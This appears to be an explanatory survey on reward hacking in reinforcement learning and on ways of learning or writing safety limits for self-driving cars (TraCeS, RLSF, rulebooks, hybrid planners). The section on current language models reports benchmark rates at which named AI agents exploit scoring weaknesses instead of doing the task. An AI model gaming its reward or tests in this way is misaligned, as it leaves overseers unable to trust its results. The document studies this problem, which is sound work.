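Capabilities other than network size also mattered. In one traffic test, finer control of acceleration left the score roughly the same but made the true result worse. In Riverraid, when the reward put too little weight on smooth flying, larger networks didn't make the true result worse, but longer training eventually did.

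Greater capability can also improve performance on the true goal. Another Riverraid reward encouraged the plane to survive without shooting, while the true measure was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some controllers, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start.

Systems can game a reward without first reaching a certain size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on simple text-based grids with a visible reward and a hidden safety measure. Some leading models scored well on the reward and badly on safety without any training on the task. Further reinforcement learning did not fix this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models could already earn some reward, so they settled into the behaviour that earned it before trying the safe alternative.

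The insulin test shows how much the results depend on what researchers choose as the true goal. Pan and colleagues rewarded lower health risk and used the patient's expected costs as the true measure. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At their prices of $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. Many patients would pay more than $1,350 to avoid a medical emergency. Later researchers used the same simulator with health as the true goal and a proxy that put too much weight on cost.

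### When a higher score can mean a worse result

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total rewards under the two reward functions. Suppose one function is the proxy and the other is the goal, and that J₁ is higher for one policy while J₂ is higher for another. Switching to the policy with the higher proxy reward then lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

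Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points to the owner. A reward of 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot can't randomize which rooms it cleans, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking of two outcomes.

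This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while policy B cleans only the attic. A earns 0.5 points under the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. B earns 1 point and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. When every randomised policy is available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's total reward depends linearly on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear measures don't rise in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed.

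For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though finding it may be hard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions. The original allowed a list of just two policies, but if the goal ranks one above the other, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree completely with the goal or reverse their order. The corrected version requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line.

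Almost every driving reward is hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition may be too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that a learner would never encounter and ignores how small the loss might be. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The result is a good reason not to assume that a carefully simplified reward is safe under unlimited optimisation, but we can't use it to tell which of two imperfect rewards is more dangerous.

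### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins with how designers choose proxies. They imagine typical behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with good results under that behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journey times.

Their definition therefore starts with a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is acceptable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states the base policy visits and the actions it takes there. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

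Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward in the merging task. They measured it on controllers that were learning to maximise speed, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on a model of human driving. The same proxy can therefore look good or bad depending on whose driving the designer studies. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving provides almost no evidence of what happens when a car does.

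Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the change from the base policy divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is r, and χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² rises to 4 with the same proxy gain, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

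This suggests penalising unfamiliar behaviour during training. The researchers tested it in five simulations, three adapted from Pan and colleagues. In the fourth, a robot that waters tomatoes also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The fifth trains a chatbot on a small model of human preferences and evaluates it with a larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

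| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, and about 25 times worse in traffic. With the penalty, the policy achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic task, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best penalty strength for each task, which a designer would struggle to find without access to the true reward.

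The penalty has to compare the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. If a car points one degree further left than a human driver would point it, its behaviour looks almost normal at any moment, but at 20 metres per second it drifts 1.7 metres sideways in five seconds. In the blood glucose simulation, a penalty on unusual actions alone failed to improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller insulin doses added up to dangerous glucose levels.

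Optimisation still causes the failure here, by leading the system into unfamiliar states. The theorem doesn't cover changes in the world. A proxy that correlates with safety in summer traffic may not do so on snow, even if the car drives as before. Recordings of ordinary driving may also contain no emergencies, so a high correlation in them can't show that the proxy is right when a child runs into the road. And if the base policy never swerves hard, the penalty will discourage a swerve that could prevent a crash.

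### Gaming by current language models

The AI security company Gray Swan published a new test of reward hacking on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The test measures how often AI agents exploit weaknesses in a scoring system instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

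Current models therefore still game their objectives, but some do so far less than others. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same setup. The two tests use different tasks, so we can't use them to measure how much OpenAI's models improved in between. Even a low rate can matter for an agent that works all day. If it had 100 opportunities to cheat each day and took 0.8% of them, it would cheat on most days.

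## Learning limits from human judgement, and the case for written rules

People can often judge whether a drive was acceptable even when they can't write down the rule behind their judgement. TraCeS, the method Low and colleagues motivate with the pothole example, learns a safety limit from such judgements, so the designer doesn't have to supply a cost function or a threshold.

### How TraCeS works

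1. The policy drives, and a person or an automatic monitor labels some of the drives. A label says whether a violation has occurred, but not when or why.
2. A neural network reads each labelled drive step by step and gives every step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated chance that no violation has yet occurred.
3. Training adjusts the factors until their products match the labels. A step that is common in accepted drives gets a factor near 1, even inside a rejected drive. A step that appears mostly in rejected drives gets a lower factor.
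4. A standard algorithm for constrained learning improves the policy, using the factors to calculate a safety cost. The policy must keep its share of acceptable drives at or above a chosen level, which Low and colleagues set at 0.9.
5. The improved policy drives differently, so the cycle repeats. TraCeS requests labels for the drives whose estimated cost is least certain.

Suppose a drive in heavy rain has three steps, with factors invented for illustration.

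| Step | Factor | Chance of no violation so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its lane | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Crosses the centre line at speed | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Returns to its lane | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its factor. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which standard algorithms need. This drive has a total cost of 0.54, which exceeds the budget of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

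The budget applies to the average drive. If the policy's other drives have factors of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, they cost 0.05 each, and up to 11% of drives can be like the one in the table. Averaging the estimated chances directly would allow 14%. The logarithmic version is never looser, and it becomes much stricter when the network is confident. Low and colleagues cap the cost of a step at 7. If all other drives cost nothing, at most 1.5% of drives can contain one step that reaches the cap.

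### What the experiments recovered

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with a simple baseline and three methods that were given more information. PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID were given the true cost and the limit, while RLSF, an earlier method, was given only the limit. The baseline was given neither and tried to learn a cost for each step and a threshold separately. The table counts the tasks on which each method kept its average cost within the limit of 25.

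| Method | Given the cost? | Given the limit? | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | Yes | 7 of 12 |
| CPPO-PID | Yes | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| RLSF | No | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| Simple baseline | No | No | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | No | No | 12 of 12 |

TraCeS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 11 of the 12 tasks, by up to 21%. It used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled attempts per task, not counting the data used to prepare the network. With only 1,000, it still stayed within the limit on every task but earned less reward. The reported costs are averages, so they don't show whether 90% of the attempts were acceptable.

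The labels were also more detailed than a single verdict on each drive. A script checked each selected attempt every 5 or 20 steps, so a 1,000-step attempt checked every 20 steps received 50 verdicts. In a separate test, which used 5,000 attempts with one verdict at the end of each, TraCeS exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. On one of those tasks, which involved a simulated running robot, the average cost was 51.

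Wrong labels did more damage on some tasks than others. The researchers randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on four tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average cost exceeded the limit at every noise level, reaching 49 at 20%. On the other three, it stayed within the limit up to 10% noise. At 20% noise, a four-legged robot running down an avenue kept its cost near the limit but lost 37% of its reward.

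The only test with human labels was small. One person watched a simulated robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled attempts, TraCeS kept the robot upright in 67% of runs, compared with 50% for RLSF and 33% for the simple baseline. Each figure comes from 30 evaluation runs, and results varied widely between each method's three training runs. Whether a robot fell is also much easier to judge than whether a car should have crossed the centre line.

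These experiments don't test the claim about potholes and weather, because the script that labelled the attempts applied the same hidden limit in all conditions. They show that TraCeS can recover a fixed limit it never sees. The researchers repeated four tasks with a limit of 50, and TraCeS stayed within it, but that limit was also the same throughout.

TraCeS could in principle learn a limit that varies. Its network keeps a summary of the drive so far, so it can give the same manoeuvre a lower factor in rain if the car's sensors detect the rain. A first test could use a hidden limit of 25 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones, and check whether the learned costs change with the weather. A stronger test would use people's verdicts on drives with real obstacles.

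### Violations that a person might forgive

TraCeS assumes that nothing later in a drive can undo a violation. The assumption is right for a collision but less suitable for a car that crosses the centre line for no visible reason and, two seconds later, turns out to have avoided a stopped lorry. Someone who labels the drive at both points may reject the first part but accept the whole.

The model can't reproduce both verdicts, because multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 never raises the estimated chance. Its best fit is a chance of 0.5 at both points, which doesn't indicate whether the manoeuvre was acceptable. Collecting only a final verdict avoids the contradiction but loses the intermediate labels that helped in the experiments.

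### Other ways to learn a limit

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced RLSF, in which an evaluator marks a segment of a drive as unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment. Every moment in the segment gets the same label, and a classifier learns which moments appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The designer must still supply the threshold.

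This overestimates danger when segments are long. Suppose a car slows gently before a junction in 100 segments, and 60 of them later contain a near miss. The method then marks the gentle braking as unsafe too. Chirra and colleagues could offset the error by relaxing the limit, but somebody has to choose how much to relax it.

In 7 of 11 environments, RLSF achieved at least about 80% of the reward of the best run with a known cost. In three simulated driving scenes, it had about as few violations as a method that was given the cost. The driving tests needed a label at every step, because the untrained car drove so badly that nearly every longer segment would have been unsafe. A script gave all the labels.

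RLSF's caution can be useful. In Low and colleagues' comparison, it had a lower average cost than TraCeS on five of eight tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it also earned more reward, although it used more than twice as many labelled attempts. A designer who already knows the right threshold may have little reason to use a method that learns it.

A system can also infer constraints from recordings of human behaviour, without asking people for judgements. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human driving to train a model that estimates how typical each small change in a car's position and speed is. Their planner avoids changes that the model rates as too unusual. On new recordings from a roundabout and a highway, the planner broke this learned constraint 0.00% of the time.

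That figure measures the planner against its own standard of normal driving, so it can't be used to check whether that standard is right. The same planner broke a written rule 4.6% to 4.7% of the time. The rule required a distance of at least 10 metres to the vehicle in front. Drivers usually leave less than that in a slow queue, so the rule may be at fault in some of these cases, but the two results together are still more informative than the zero alone.

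Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, trained a network to predict the cost of 512 paths that the car could actually follow. The predicted cost accounts for six ways the traffic might develop, using the worst of them for the first second and their probability-weighted average after that. On a standard set of recorded drives, the planned paths collided 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3, an earlier planner that also learns costs. The recorded traffic couldn't react to the car, so the test evaluated the planned paths but not actual driving.

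The network learned danger from written rules as well as from human driving. During training, it had to assign other paths a higher cost than the human driver's path, and the required difference rose sharply if a path hit something or left the road. Without these two conditions, the collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.20%.

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a general-purpose vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to score the safety of driving scenes from 0 to 1. When the score is low, training gives less weight to reward. In a simulated four-lane task, adding the scores cut the average safety cost from 21.59 to 18.75. The cost fell in all six groups of tasks, but the four-lane results varied enough between runs that the true improvement there is uncertain. The trained car reached its destination in only 20% of four-lane drives.

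The scores can reflect circumstances that a distance limit would miss. In one example, the model gave a mountain road a lower score because of fog, although the car ahead was at a safe distance. But its instructions contain many hand-written limits, such as a score of 0.3 if the car ahead is less than 10 metres away and 0.05 if a large object blocks the view within 2 metres. The model can interpolate between these limits, but a person still had to choose them.

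### How learned limits fail

The most serious events have the least data. Qu and colleagues found that the safety score could stay high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. They had collected their data with well-trained simulated drivers, which rarely crashed, and some of the crashes came from behind, where the model had no camera view. To correct this, they added a written rule that caps the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's own measure of danger exceeds 0.9.

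Learned costs can also fail on unfamiliar roads. Abouelazm and colleagues measured how often their network gives an unsafe path a higher cost than a safe one; guessing would score 50%. The network scored 86% on recordings like those used in training and 63% on new recordings from Germany. The planner still collided less often on the German recordings (0.68%) than SparseDrive (2.73%), which predicts paths directly, so it could choose reasonable paths even though it ranked the full set poorly.

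Labelling mistakes do more harm when unacceptable behaviour is rare. An acceptance rate of 0.9 may suit a simulated robot, but a car that drives unacceptably once in ten trips is useless. Suppose the target is one unacceptable drive in 10,000, the policy just meets it, and people wrongly reject 1% of good drives. Among 10,000 labels there will be about 100 mistaken rejections and one correct one. Labelling more drives would help only if the mistakes are random.

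People's mistakes often aren't random. If every labeller watches from inside the car, they may all accept a close pass that frightens a cyclist. Low and colleagues flipped labels at random, which doesn't test for this kind of shared bias. They acknowledge that operators may also become stricter over time and that TraCeS may then need recalibrating.

A policy can exploit a learned limit just as it can a written one. For example, training on the visual reward model Robometer made a robot arm open the wrong drawer more often. TraCeS partly protects against this by collecting new labels as the policy changes. But it selects drives for labelling where the network's predictions are uncertain, so if the policy finds bad behaviour that the network rates as acceptable with high confidence, a person may never see those drives.

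Choosing uncertain drives did help on average. With 1,000 labels, random selection exceeded the limit on two of the 12 tasks and uncertainty-based selection on none. RLSF instead requests labels for drives that contain unfamiliar states, which could catch a new trick even when the classifier is confident. A sensible compromise would be to use part of the labelling budget on random drives to check the network's uncertainty estimates.

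### Inspection, testing and the law

A written rule lets outsiders find a specific mistake. After the crash in Tempe, investigators could identify the one-second delay and the limits on braking, and Uber could change them. If a neural network had learned the delay instead, investigators could have measured it but might not have found a single cause. However, Uber's engineers could also inspect the rules before the crash, and that did not prevent it.

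Written rules are also easier to test. In any scene, engineers can check whether the car obeyed "Stay stopped while the school bus's signals are on". If a rule is simple enough, they can even prove that the planner always obeys it, given correct inputs. A learned limit needs statistical evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 relevant situations, engineers need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and they have to test again after retraining. Written rules therefore help anyone who has to certify a car, but correct inputs are a large assumption, since Waymo's cars have failed to recognise lane closures.

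Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye gave the link to law as their reason for writing down Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) explains that the model is supposed to match how people interpret the law and still produce a useful way of driving. The paper also questions whether machine learning can arrive at legal rules. But it offers only partial support for written rules, because it argues that fixed codes can't capture human ethical decisions, which depend on upbringing, culture and emotion.

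Traffic law contains both fixed thresholds, such as speed limits, and standards that require judgement. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, visibility and traffic. A car can stay within every numerical limit and still break that law in fog, so a designer who wants it to follow the law closely still has to decide what speed is reasonable.

### Ordering rules by priority

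Designers who prefer written rules can order them by priority instead of combining them with weights, as Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) do in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The planner compares outcomes on the most important rule first and considers a lower rule only if the outcomes tie on the higher ones.

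Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and the oncoming lane is clear. The rules, in order of priority, are to leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space, stay on the correct side of the centre line, and avoid delay. These rules and the 1.5-metre figure are illustrative.

| Path | Missing space for the cyclist | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
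| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 60 s |

The first rule forbids squeezing past. The rule about the line then conflicts with the rule about delay and takes priority, so the car stays behind.

A planner with weights might give 10 penalty points per metre of missing space, 2 per metre over the line and 0.02 per second of delay. Squeezing past adds 7 points, crossing the line adds 1.4 and waiting adds 1.2, so this car also stays behind. But if oncoming traffic makes crossing impossible and the expected delay exceeds 350 seconds, it squeezes past the cyclist, whereas a car following the ordered rules would keep waiting however long the delay.

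In the original scene, the strict order makes the car follow the cyclist for an hour rather than cross the line into an empty lane. If the designer instead ranks avoiding delay above staying on its side of the line, the car crosses to save a single second. Most drivers would wait briefly and then pass, which neither order produces. The designer could count only delays longer than 70 seconds, but that brings back a fixed threshold, and the right number depends on the road.

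Ordering the rules makes a specification easier to extend. A new rule at the bottom of the list can't override the existing rules, because it only affects the choice between outcomes that they leave tied. Censi and colleagues work out more generally which changes to a rulebook preserve earlier constraints. A complete order also determines which hazard takes priority in every pair (190 pairs for 20 hazards), but that priority is the same in all conditions. Designers can leave some rules unranked, but the planner then needs another way to choose when those rules conflict.

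Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for law, ethics and local culture, and used them on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company. This is good evidence that engineers can build a working car with rulebooks, but it doesn't show that ordered rules are safer than weights or learned costs.

### Learned planners with written checks

Many researchers who work on learning safety limits want to keep some written rules. Low and colleagues describe TraCeS as complementary to safety filters, which block dangerous actions as the system runs. They recommend learning the limits when nobody can write an adequate specification. TraCeS permits violations while it learns, and a filter could prevent some of them.

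In the dissertation *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, which drew on work at Volkswagen, Rosbach (2024) argues for learning only what is hard to model by hand. Rosbach objects to networks that handle the whole task because they lack interpretability, reliability and explicit constraints. In the hybrid approach, a network predicts the reward weights for each situation, and a conventional planner uses them to compare paths. An engineer can then read the weights behind a particular decision but cannot tell why the network produced them.

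Waymo puts its written rules after the planner, in the onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory. If the check rejects a trajectory, the car needs a safe alternative. In a red-light example from Abouelazm and colleagues, SparseDrive proposed several paths that all entered the junction, so a check that could only choose among them could not produce a safe plan.

Their own planner applies the rule earlier, before it forms its final proposals. An outside signal, here from the traffic light itself, gives each path a penalty E between 0 and 1, and the planner changes the path's learned cost to

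new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × 100

where 100 is the highest possible cost. If a path through the red light has a learned cost of 20 and E is 1, its new cost is 100. The planner then found paths that stopped in time. This was one example and not a measured success rate, and the method relies on the light transmitting its state correctly.

A written check can also forbid the right action, as Uber's limit on braking did in Tempe. If a check bans the oncoming lane outright, the car can't go round the pothole, however good its learned planner is. A check that bans only paths with a likely collision leaves the choice of lane to the planner when the oncoming lane is clear.
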